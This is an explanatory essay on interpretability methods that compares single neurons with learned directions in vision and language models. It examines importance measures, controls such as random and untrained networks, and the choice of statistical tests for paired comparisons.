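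In the revised study, distributed features were therefore still easier to recognise than neurons, but they were no longer more important in ResNet50. These results are compatible because a direction that responds only to grass may be easy to recognise, yet influence the logits no more than a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

### Comparing the two networks

Testing directions instead of neurons also changes which network looks more interpretable. In the controlled experiment, people were right 76.2% of the time for neurons in ResNet50 and 77.1% for those in VGG16. For directions, they were right 85.1% of the time for ResNet50 and 81.5% for VGG16.

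Colin and colleagues link the change to how closely the directions line up with neurons, since ResNet50 had the lower alignment score (0.40 against 0.45). If the two don't line up well, looking at neurons alone will make a network seem harder to interpret than it is.

The importance results don't follow the same pattern. The significant advantage of directions over neurons was in VGG16, whose directions are closer to single neurons. If a more distributed code made directions more important, we would expect the larger advantage in ResNet50. With only two networks and a small difference in alignment, this could easily be due to chance or some other difference between the networks. Still, it suggests that we can't infer how much a network relies on directions from how distributed they are.

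### Principal components in AlexNet

In an older paper, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020; final version 2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They judged each by its completeness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the network does, and by whether people could interpret it.

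They measured completeness in two ways, starting with explained variance. This is the share of the total variation in a layer's activations that the top k directions account for:

share explained = (variance along the top k directions) / (variance along all directions)

In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, Dey and colleagues found that 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share with individual neurons took the 2,782 with the highest variance.

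The numbers show that many neurons in this layer rise and fall together. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which are both 0 on one half of the images and both 1 on the other half. Each neuron has a variance of 0.25, or half the total. Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the activation is either 0 or 1.41, which gives a variance of 0.5, so this one direction explains all of the variance.

We can't use explained variance to determine whether the network relies more on principal components or on neurons, because the top k principal components always explain at least as much variance as any k neurons. They are constructed to explain the most variance of any k perpendicular directions, and any k neurons are one such set. The size of the gap is still informative.

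A direction with high variance may also have little effect on the output. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes this point about a different measure of completeness, based on how accurately the network can classify images using only a given set of directions. PCA scores best on this measure only under assumptions that the paper calls "extremely stringent". The directions that best reconstruct the activations aren't necessarily the ones that best preserve the predictions.

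Dey and colleagues' second measure of completeness directly tests the effect on the output. They removed principal components one after another, starting with the highest variance, and tracked AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They did the same with neurons. In most layers, removing the top principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons.

This is better evidence than explained variance, but removing equal numbers of components and neurons doesn't remove equal amounts of the activation. In the first fully connected layer, the top 42 components contain 80% of the variance, while the top 42 neurons contain far less. The larger loss of accuracy from removing components shows that a few components carry a lot of information the network needs, but not that the network would rely more on a component than on a group of neurons with the same variance.

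Some of the advantage of principal components over single neurons in AlexNet may also come from redundancy among the neurons, since removing a component removes every copy of a shared signal at once.

The order of removal also matters, because the neurons with the highest variance are not necessarily the ones that affect accuracy most. Bau and colleagues instead ranked VGG16's neurons by their effect on one class and found small groups of very important neurons. AlexNet's neurons might have compared better with principal components if Dey and colleagues had ranked both by their effect on accuracy.

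Neither of their measures repeats the test by Colin and colleagues, who scored each neuron and each direction separately. The AlexNet result shows that the main directions of variation matter a great deal as a group, but not whether a typical direction matters more than a typical neuron.

### Can people interpret principal components?

To test interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two series of images for each neuron or component. One series ordered the images by their position along that neuron's or component's direction, so that whatever the direction encodes should change gradually from left to right. The other showed the same images in random order. Participants had to pick the series with the coherent progression.

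On average, people did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

This seems to contradict *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, which says a major limitation of principal components is that they lack human interpretability. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as interpretable. People can see that a series of pictures changes gradually from dark to light, or from smooth to rough, without being able to name a single concept behind it. They might also find it easier to see a progression along a component simply because the activations vary more in that direction.

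Some evidence suggests that principal components can recover meaningful directions in simple cases. In an earlier thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, Dey tested a related method on an artificial set of filters that detect stripes. The method correctly identified the properties that the filters were built to respond to. It also identified properties that filters respond to in the first two layers of Inception v1. Early layers mostly detect simple patterns, so the method may not work for the objects or parts of objects detected in later layers.

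Other methods search for interpretable directions more directly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) introduced an automatic score for how easy a feature is to interpret and checked it against a large collection of human judgments of neurons. It then used its own search method to find directions in convolutional networks that were easier to interpret than individual neurons.

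Searching for a direction matters because an arbitrary one is usually worse than a neuron. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the *Network Dissection* study, found that random rotations made the axes less recognisable in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet as well as in those trained on scenes.

### Sparse autoencoders in newer work

More recent studies of vision models often use sparse autoencoders instead of NMF or PCA. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the neurons in vision-language models with the directions that an autoencoder had learned. It gave each neuron and direction a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate it are very similar to one another, as judged by a separate image model.

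The autoencoder found more high-scoring directions when its dictionary was larger or when fewer directions could be active at once. Measuring the resemblance between images with a different image model gave a very similar pattern, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one model's measure of similarity.

These scores are evidence that recognisable directions also exist in models other than convolutional classifiers. But they are calculated from the images that activate a direction, so they don't measure how removing it would change the output.

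*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how removing directions affected the output of a classifier of aircraft photographs. Removing a single direction lowered the logit of the correct class by only 0.007 on average across eight selected directions. Suppressing the direction globally lowered it by 0.098 on average, while suppressing randomly chosen directions globally had almost no effect. None of these removals changed the predicted class.

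The correct class's lead over its rivals fell by 0.007 and 0.113, similar to the small logit drops, so the classifier came only slightly closer to choosing another aircraft.

Changing the photographs had much larger effects than changing the directions. The paper concludes that the directions are useful for locating the parts of an image that matter to the prediction, but that the classifier's evidence is spread over many directions and image positions. The same part of an aircraft can activate several directions, so covering it in the photograph removes more information than switching off one direction.

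The experiment didn't include single neurons, so we can't know from it whether they would have had even smaller effects. But it shows that a learned direction can matter more than a random one and still have too little influence to change any prediction.

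## Is it fair to compare one neuron with one direction?

Neurons and directions are two ways of dividing the same activation vector into parts. If there are fewer directions than neurons, each direction is a larger part on average, so removing one lowers the logit more than removing a neuron does. Directions can therefore look more important even when both describe the activation equally well.

### Fewer parts, larger drops

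Suppose a last layer has four neurons, class weights w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and no constant. An image with the activation a = (2, 2, 1, 1) has a logit of 6. Removing the neurons one at a time lowers the logit by 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5.

We can also write the activation as a sum of two directions:

a = 2·(1, 1, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 1, 1)

Removing the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) lowers the logit by 4 and removing (0, 0, 1, 1) lowers it by 2, an average of 3. The drops add up to 6 for both the directions and the single neurons. The average is twice as large for directions only because there are half as many directions as neurons.

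It doesn't even matter which neurons each direction combines. If we pair neuron 1 with neuron 3 and neuron 2 with neuron 4, the activation is (2, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 2, 0, 1). Each part now has a drop of 3, so the average is still 3. In general, if n parts add up to the activation of a linear layer, then

average drop = (y − b) / n

where y is the logit and b is its constant.

Colin and colleagues learned ten directions for each neuron they studied, while the layers of ResNet50 have between 64 and 2,048 channels. Suppose a layer with 2,048 channels contributes 20 to a logit. If ten directions reproduce the layer's activation exactly, removing one would lower the logit by 2 on average. Removing one neuron would lower it by about 0.01 on average, so the average drop would be about 205 times larger for directions than for neurons, whatever the directions represent.

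The 205 to 1 advantage from counting parts is arithmetic, not a published finding about the study, and the real advantage could be much smaller. Most of the 80 neurons have several ReLUs after them, so their drops don't necessarily sum. The study also scored each neuron on the images that activate it most, where it probably contributes far more than an average neuron.

Still, it would fit the larger advantage for directions that the 2024 version reported in deeper layers. Layers in the layer1 group have 64 or 256 channels and those in layer4 have 512 or 2,048, so the arithmetic gives directions a larger advantage in layer4. But it also predicts some advantage in layer1, where the 2024 version found none.

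Comparing the average drop per part favours neurons when the dictionary has more elements than the layer has neurons. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 directions, about five times the number of neurons, to describe the last activation vector of a ResNet50. If the drops in each set add up to the same logit, the average drop is about five times as large for neurons.

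However, only the directions active in an image can affect its logit. If a sparse autoencoder has 8,192 directions but activates only 32 at a time, those 32 together account for the whole reconstructed logit. So when we score a direction only on images that activate it, the number of directions active at once matters more than the total number.

K-means, another way of learning a dictionary, is the extreme case. It represents each image by a single typical pattern, so removing that pattern removes the whole reconstruction. At the last layer of ResNet50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.66 for K-means and 0.57 for NMF. K-means would tend to have a larger drop per element than NMF even though it reconstructs the activations less accurately.

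### Does the 2026 result rule this out?

One objection is that the 2026 version found no significant difference between single neurons and directions in ResNet50. That version used gradient times input, which equals the logit drop in a linear layer, so counting parts should have favoured directions there too.

The reply is stronger than it first appears, because the argument about totals works for gradient times input at every layer. Write ∇y for the list of the neurons' slopes. The neurons' scores add up to a·∇y. If the directions reproduce the activation exactly, their scores add up to

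u₁(v₁·∇y) + u₂(v₂·∇y) + … = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …)·∇y = a·∇y

Ten directions would therefore share the same total as 2,048 neurons.

But the total may be close to zero. In the earlier example of two redundant neurons, every slope is 0, so the total is 0 and there is nothing to divide. The total could also be positive on some images and negative on others, which would cancel out the advantage of having fewer parts. Colin and colleagues don't report these totals.

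They also leave out some details of how they calculated the scores. Their formula is

GI(x, v) = v ⊙ ∂f(x)/∂v

where f(x) is the logit, v is either a neuron's axis or a direction, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This gives a list of numbers, but the comparison needs one number per element. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers got from one to the other, how they scaled the directions, or whether v includes the direction's weight on the image. These choices matter, as we can see by scoring neuron 1 and the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) in four ways:

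| Score | Neuron 1 | Direction (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times slope | 2 | 4 |
| Slope alone | 1 | 2 |
| Slope alone, with the direction rescaled to length 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Weight times slope, averaged over the neurons in the direction | 2 | 2 |

The direction scores twice as much as the neuron in the first two rows, but the same in the last.

For convolutional layers, the researchers also had to choose whether to add up or average a channel's scores across positions. A typical channel in layer3 covers 14 × 14 = 196 positions, so the sum is 196 times as large as the average. Using the sum for neurons and the average for directions, or the reverse, would greatly distort the comparison, but using the same method for both would not. Positive and negative scores at different positions can also cancel, unless the researchers took absolute values first.

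The size of the reconstruction error also matters. If the dictionary for our example contained only (1, 1, 0, 0), it would reconstruct the activation as (2, 2, 0, 0), with a logit of 4. The missing 2 units would count towards the neurons' scores but not towards any direction's. Neither version reports how much of the logit the ten directions reproduce, or whether the researchers measured importance at the original activation or at its reconstruction. To reconcile the two results, we would need these details and both measures calculated on the same elements.

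### Which images and which directions?

Colin and colleagues scored each neuron and each direction on its own 300 most activating images. This favours neurons and directions that are rarely active but have a large effect when they are. Suppose removing a direction lowers the logit by 10 on 300 of the 50,000 validation images and by 0 on the rest, while removing a neuron lowers it by 2 on every image. On their own top 300 images, the direction scores 10 and the neuron scores 2. Over all the images, the direction averages 0.06 and the neuron averages 2.

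Both averages are valid. The average over the top images measures how much an element matters when it is strongly present, while the average over the full set measures how much the network depends on it overall. Scoring both elements of a pair on the same images would at least prevent a difference in images from looking like a difference in importance.

A similar problem came up in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which scored how well a description of a feature predicts its activations. As a check, the researchers repeated the scoring on randomly chosen text. They expected this to give the learned directions scores that were too low, because those directions were active less often than the alternatives.

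The comparison can also favour the direction because Colin and colleagues chose the direction that most often has the largest weight, but didn't choose the neurons this way. In our example, this rule picks (1, 1, 0, 0), which has a drop of 4, while a neuron chosen at random has an average drop of 1.5. Choosing the neuron by the same rule would give a drop of 2, which reduces the ratio from 2.7 to 2.

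Even the largest weight depends on how we scale the directions. We can write 2·(1, 1, 0, 0) as 1·(2, 2, 0, 0) without changing the activation, and then both directions in the example have a weight of 1. Rescaling every direction to the same length before selecting one would remove this ambiguity.

Another difference is that Colin and colleagues fitted each dictionary to 300 validation images, whereas ResNet50 learned its neurons from a separate training set. A dictionary can adapt to quirks of the images it is fitted to. In the extreme case, each image's activation could be its own direction in the dictionary. The reconstruction would then be perfect, and removing an image's direction would remove its entire logit, but the dictionary might be useless on new images.

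Ten directions for 300 images are far from this extreme. Still, one could easily check for the problem by fitting the dictionary to half of the images and measuring importance on the other half. Bau and colleagues took a similar precaution with VGG16's neurons.

### Four ways to make the comparison fairer

In our four-neuron example, neither description has an advantage beyond the number of parts. A fair comparison should therefore give the same result for both. Here are four possible remedies, the first with two definitions of "amount":

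| Comparison | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison: average drop per element | 1.5 | 3 |
| Drop from removing an equal amount, measured by length | 2 | 2.83 |
| Drop from removing an equal amount, measured by the sum of the entries | 2 | 2 |
| Drop from removing neurons 1 and 2 together, or the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Average drop for two random groups of neurons, or the two directions | 3 | 3 |
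| Logit left after removing half of the elements, largest drops first | 2 | 2 |

To remove equal amounts, we need to decide how to measure them. Removing neuron 1 takes away (2, 0, 0, 0), which has length 2. The same length along the direction is (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0), and removing it lowers the logit by 2.83. If we match the sum of the entries instead, we remove (1, 1, 0, 0), and the logit falls by 2.

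Matching by length still favours the direction because its angle to the class weights is smaller than the neuron's. This may be a real advantage, but every class has a direction parallel to its weights, which would have an even larger effect. Matching the amounts removed also means removing only part of the direction, so the comparison no longer measures the effect of losing the whole feature.

Removing a group of neurons avoids this problem, but we have to decide how large the group should be. The alignment score in the 2026 version offers a guide. For a direction with no negative entries in a layer of p neurons, the score is

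(√p − sum of entries / length) / (√p − 1)

A direction that draws equally on 100 of 256 neurons has a score of (16 − 10)/15 = 0.40, the average Colin and colleagues found for ResNet50. Removing such a direction changes 100 neurons, so it may be fairer to compare it with a group of 100 neurons than with one neuron.

The group comparison can still reveal a real advantage for directions, such as when a direction separates two features that the neurons mix together. For example, two neurons might have class weights (2, −1) and an activation of (3, 4), which is the sum of the directions (2, 1) and (1, 3). The logit is 2. Removing (2, 1) lowers it by 3, while removing both neurons lowers it by only 2, because this also removes (1, 3), which contributes −1 to the logit.

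With the curves used in concept deletion, we don't have to choose a single group size. In the four-neuron example, removing neurons in order of their drops takes the logit from 6 to 4, 2, 1 and 0, while removing directions takes it from 6 to 2 and 0. The directions seem more important if we plot the logit against the number of elements removed, but the two curves are identical if we plot it against the share removed and join the points with straight lines.

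Counting elements may still be the right choice for someone who wants a short explanation, and language model researchers often use such curves to compare circuit sizes. But a shorter list of directions doesn't show that the network relies more on distributed representations.

### Random directions as a control

A random direction is spread over many neurons but isn't learned from the data. If occluding learned directions causes larger drops than occluding random ones, being spread over many neurons can't fully explain the drops for learned directions.

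This control doesn't correct for the number of parts, though. A random set of four perpendicular directions also divides our logit of 6 into four parts, so the average drop is 1.5, the same as for neurons. The two directions in the example have an average drop of 3, so they would seem more important than the random ones. Dividing the neurons into two random groups, as in the table above, is a better control because it also gives an average of 3.

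Some researchers match the length of the change instead. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) changed activations along directions from 15 sparse autoencoders and measured how strongly this affected the output. Random changes of the same length scored 13.4%, and the directions from all 15 autoencoders did better. However, the directions from 13 of the autoencoders did worse than a much simpler one, found by subtracting the average activation in one condition from the average in another.

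The score depended heavily on the size of the change, and random directions scored up to 48% when the changes were larger. A large effect from a learned direction therefore means little unless an equally large random change has a smaller effect. Training the same kind of dictionary from a different random starting point also changed the score by up to 18.4 percentage points, so one dictionary may not be typical of its method.

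### Dictionaries with random parts

A stricter control is to build a dictionary from random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this for language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained the encoder, the part of the autoencoder that calculates the weights. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values and trained the directions. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

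They compared these dictionaries with fully trained ones in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One test used the single most informative direction to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, with guessing at 0.50. Another tried to change one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving other facts alone. These are the results for one type of autoencoder:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Changing a fact |
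|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of the directions were also almost as accurate for the version with limited movement (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

Korznikov and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that random baselines match trained dictionaries. Completely random directions were clearly worse at changing facts. Trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 comparisons and at changing facts in 20.

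The version with limited movement isn't really random either. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction could meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful feature. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit still left room to learn a lot. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the score for changing facts fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

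The experiments show how a large dictionary can get good scores by chance. The concept test used the best of 73,728 directions, 32 times the number of dimensions in the layer. Comparing this direction with the layer's best single neuron would favor the direction, because it was picked from a much larger pool. The fact-changing test altered a selected set of directions together, so we can't use it to work out how much any one of them matters.

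A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth type found 43% of them.

They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. Their only check on a vision model used CLIP, which links images with text, and compared example images for trained and random dictionaries. Some trained directions were clearer, but the difference was not always sharp.

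### Untrained networks

Another control is to repeat the comparison on a network with random weights. An untrained ResNet50 still produces logits, so we can measure how far they drop. If directions beat neurons by the same margin in this network, the advantage doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this control to test how easy directions are to describe. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 directions from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which words would activate each direction.

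The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. Consistent patterns in the text may therefore be enough to produce directions that are easy to describe, even in a random network.

However, directions in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. The description scores largely did not reflect this difference.

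*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found a clearer difference with Pythia-1B. Dictionaries from the trained model did much better than those from an untrained model at detecting concepts with a few directions, but only slightly better on automatic descriptions. On one test that removes directions to disrupt a probe, the untrained model scored higher. The researchers warn that this may be misleading, because the probes were much less accurate on the untrained model to begin with.

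## Which statistical tests suit the comparison?

Colin and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney test in 2024 and a paired t-test in 2026. On the same scores, one of these tests can show a clear difference while the other shows none.

### Ranking two groups

Here are some invented logit drops for six neurons and the directions paired with them:

| Pair | Neuron | Direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
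| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

The Mann-Whitney test ignores the pairing and works as follows:

1. Rank all 12 drops from smallest to largest. The neurons get ranks 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and the directions get 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12.
2. Add up the directions' ranks, which gives 42.
3. Subtract the lowest total that six directions could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. The result is U = 21.
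4. Compare U with the value we would expect if the two groups didn't differ.

If we compare every direction with every neuron, U is the number of comparisons in which the direction has the larger drop. Here that is 21 of the 36 comparisons, so there is a 58% chance that a randomly chosen direction has a larger drop than a randomly chosen neuron. This percentage is called the probability of superiority.

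For groups of m and n scores from the same distribution, U has a mean of mn/2 and a variance of mn(m + n + 1)/12, as *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable* (2019) sets out. In our example these are 18 and 39, so

z = (21 − 18) / √39 = 0.48

This corresponds to a p-value of about .63. For groups this small, we can instead count all 924 ways of dividing the ranks between them, which gives an exact p-value of .70. Neither p-value is evidence of a difference.

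The test assumes that all the scores are independent. It can also give a small p-value when two groups have the same mean and median but different spreads, as *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* points out. A significant result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that directions have a larger average drop.

### Comparing within pairs

In the table, every direction has a larger drop than its own neuron. The Mann-Whitney test misses this because the drops vary much more from pair to pair than within a pair. Tests for matched pairs use only the last column:

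- The t-test divides the average difference, 0.5, by its standard error, 0.037. This gives t = 13.7 and p < .001.
- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Here all six are positive, so the total is 21, the highest possible.
- The sign-flip permutation test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and recalculates the average each time. Only two of the 64 combinations give an average at least as far from zero as 0.5.

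The last two tests both give p = 2/64 = .03, the lowest value possible with six pairs. The t-test can give a lower value because it assumes the differences follow a bell curve.

Colin and colleagues derived each direction from its neuron's own images, so a paired test is the right choice. The 2024 version used the Mann-Whitney test, which ignores the pairs, but this probably didn't produce its result. If the scores in a pair tend to rise and fall together, as they do in our table, the Mann-Whitney test overstates the uncertainty and is more likely to miss a real difference.

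### When one drop is enormous

The switch from ranks to averages could have had the opposite effect. Suppose the neurons still have drops of 1 to 6, but the directions now have drops of 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 100. These are the p-values for both examples:

| Test | First example | Example with one enormous drop |
|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney (exact) | .70 | .002 |
| t-test on pairs | < .001 | .22 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | .03 | .03 |
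| Sign-flip permutation | .03 | .03 |

In the second example every direction beats every neuron, yet the t-test isn't significant. The differences are 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 94. The 94 raises the average to 20.7 but also raises the standard error to 14.7, so t is only 1.4.

If one positive difference is much larger than all the others, t will be close to 1 however many pairs there are. The t of 0.93 for ResNet50 fits this pattern, but many sets of differences without such an outlier would give the same value. A plot of the 78 differences would show whether a few are much larger than the rest.

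Deleting extreme drops to make the data fit the t-test would be a mistake, because a direction with a very large drop may be one that the network depends on heavily. We need the average difference for claims about how much directions contribute in total. The median difference and the share of pairs in which the direction scores higher are more useful for claims about a typical direction. The signed-rank test is less suitable for very skewed differences, since it assumes that they are spread symmetrically around their centre.

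### What counts as one observation?

A z-value can't be interpreted without the number of observations behind it. *Enhanced Lepage-type test statistics for location-scale shifts with right-skewed data* (2025) derives the variance of U/(mn), which lets us convert z into a chance of superiority:

chance of superiority = 0.5 + z × √[(1/m + 1/n + 1/(mn)) / 12]

The z of 5.86 in the 2024 version corresponds to a 77% chance of superiority if each group contained 80 scores. If the test had used a separate score for each of the 300 images per element, each group would have contained 24,000 scores, and the chance of superiority would be only 51.5%. Colin and colleagues define importance as the average drop over the 300 images, so the test probably used 80 scores per group.

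Using all 24,000 scores would also have been pseudoreplication, the error of treating related measurements as if they were independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example with two rats, each measured ten times, to test whether they come from a population with an average of 50. A t-test on all 20 measurements gives p = 0.00000027, but a t-test on the two rats' averages gives p = .287. By measuring the same two rats more often, we learn more about them but almost nothing new about other rats.

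The problem is worse when measurements of the same rat are very similar. The intraclass correlation captures this:

intraclass correlation = variance between rats / (variance between rats + variance within rats)

The intraclass correlation is 0 if measurements of the same rat are no more alike than measurements of different rats, and 1 if all measurements of the same rat are identical. Lazic cites a calculation for two groups of ten observations in which a correlation of only 0.30 would raise a test's false-positive rate from the intended 5% to 37%.

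We can apply the same idea to neurons. If each element has k scores with an intraclass correlation of r, the scores are worth about as much as

total number of scores / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.30, the 24,000 scores in a group are worth about 265.

The mistake, called pseudoreplication, is common in biology. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) reports that it affects more than half of published experiments in some fields.

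Using more images per element would make little difference to the precision of the comparison. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the importance of connections in GPT-2-small varies between inputs. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they calculated the effects exactly, and often larger than the mean when they estimated the effects from slopes. If image classifiers behave similarly, averaging over 300 images would reduce the uncertainty in one element's score to about 3% of its mean for exact effects and 6% or more for slopes. The differences between neurons are probably much larger than this, so it is better to test more neurons than to use more images.

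The right unit of analysis also depends on how far we want to generalise. Eighty neurons from ResNet50 count as 80 observations about ResNet50, but for a claim about image classifiers in general, each network is one observation. ResNet50 and VGG16 then give us a sample of two, like Lazic's two rats.

*Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of removing directions from language models, tests these two kinds of claim separately. To find out whether a direction matters within a model, it compares the effect of removing that direction with the effects of removing 500 random directions from the same layer. To compare two model designs, it counts each separately trained model as one observation. One such test uses eight models of one design and four of the other.

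### Mixed-effects models

The simplest remedy for pseudoreplication is to average the related measurements first, as Colin and colleagues seem to have done with the 300 images. A mixed-effects model keeps all the measurements but includes the reasons why some of them are alike. For logit drops it could be

drop = average for neurons + extra for directions + layer + pair + image + remainder

Our goal is to estimate the second term. The layer, pair and image terms are random effects, so we treat the layers, pairs and images in the study as samples from larger collections and estimate how much each collection varies.

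Researchers who record from brain cells often need models with random effects, because several cells come from the same animal. *Dose- and state-dependent enhancement of hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neuron excitability*, a study of rats, recorded about 2.2 cells per animal and gave each animal its own random effect. The 80 ResNet50 neurons come from 43 layers, about 1.9 per layer, so a random effect for layers makes sense for the same reason.

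In 2024, Colin and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to analyse their experiments with people, but not to analyse importance. For the first experiment, the model predicted whether each answer would be correct, with random effects for the participant and for the neuron or direction, and let the gap between neurons and directions vary from one case to another. Accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher for directions than for neurons, and the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times higher (p = .04).

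In the 2026 version, after slightly different exclusions, a Mann-Whitney test on the accuracies from this experiment gave p < .001. The two results probably differ so much because the study used only 80 neurons and 80 directions. Some are easier to recognise than others, so another 80 of each might give a different gap in accuracy, and the mixed-effects model allows for this.

Treating the answers as independent makes a large difference to the 2024 result. The 138 participants each completed 40 trials, which makes about 2,760 answers per condition. If the answers were independent, the 95% intervals for the two accuracies would be ±1.4 and ±1.5 percentage points, exactly as the paper reports. The 4.7-point gap would then have a z of about 4.5 and a p-value far below .001, but the mixed-effects model gives a z of only 2.04.

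For a claim about neurons and directions in general, p = .04 is the better value to use. Two other experiments, analyzed with the same kind of model, also support the advantage of directions, with p < .001 for the one that controlled for the type of object and p = .01 for the one with synthetic pictures.

### What p = .36 leaves open

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, warn that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that there is one but the study was too small, or its measurements too variable, to detect it. The ResNet50 result (p = .36) could mean either.

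To see which differences are still plausible, we can add intervals to the earlier estimates of the average difference, measured in standard deviations of the differences:

- ResNet50: 0.11, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.33
- VGG16: 0.38, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.61

The ResNet50 difference is about 0.0002 in the original units of gradient times input, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.0002 to 0.0006. How large this is depends on how important a typical neuron is. If neurons average 0.01, the top of the interval is a 6% difference, but if they average 0.0005, directions could be more than twice as important as neurons.

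The ResNet50 interval includes zero, but it also includes most of the lower half of the VGG16 interval. Comparing the two effects directly gives a difference of about 0.28 and a p-value of roughly .09. So although the result is significant in VGG16 and not in ResNet50, we don't have strong evidence that the networks differ.

The study could also easily have missed a small effect. If the true difference in ResNet50 were 0.2 standard deviations, a test with 78 pairs would detect it only about 40% of the time.

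### Testing for equality

No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter, provided we first decide how small that is. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. With a margin of Δ on either side of zero, we calculate

t_L = (average difference + Δ) / standard error

t_U = (average difference − Δ) / standard error

We can rule out differences below −Δ if t_L is high enough, and differences above Δ if t_U is low enough. When both tests are significant at the 5% level, the two sides are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ.

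For ResNet50, the 90% interval for the difference between neurons and directions runs from about −0.08 to 0.29 standard deviations. The two would just count as equivalent with a margin of 0.3 (p = .045), but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of 0.2 (p = .20). Because the conclusion depends on the margin, researchers need to choose it before they see the data.

Lakens (2017) suggests in *Equivalence Tests* that when theory offers no guidance, researchers can set the equivalence margin at the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. With 78 pairs, the margin is about 0.33, and ResNet50 would pass the equivalence test. But 0.33 is nearly as large as the difference in VGG16, which Colin and colleagues count as an advantage for directions. A margin set this way depends on what the study could detect rather than on which differences matter.

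A margin based on ratios would be easier to interpret. Tomek and colleagues give the example of drug testing, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their measured levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. We could apply the same limits to the ratio of the average importance of directions to that of neurons, as long as both averages are clearly positive.

Showing equivalence within a narrower margin requires more pairs. Based on Lakens's figures, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require about 96 pairs for a margin of 0.3, 215 for 0.2 and 857 for 0.1, even if the true difference is zero.

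### At least as important

Someone who recommends directions because people recognise them more easily than neurons may only need to show that directions are at least as relevant to the network's decisions. This non-inferiority claim needs only the first of the two one-sided tests, because it still holds if directions are much more important.

For VGG16, the whole interval is above zero, so directions pass with any margin. For ResNet50, the lower end of the 90% interval is −0.08, so directions would pass with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations (p = .04) but not with a margin of 0.05. The evidence that directions are at least as important as single neurons is considerably stronger than the evidence that they are more important, although nobody set a margin in advance.

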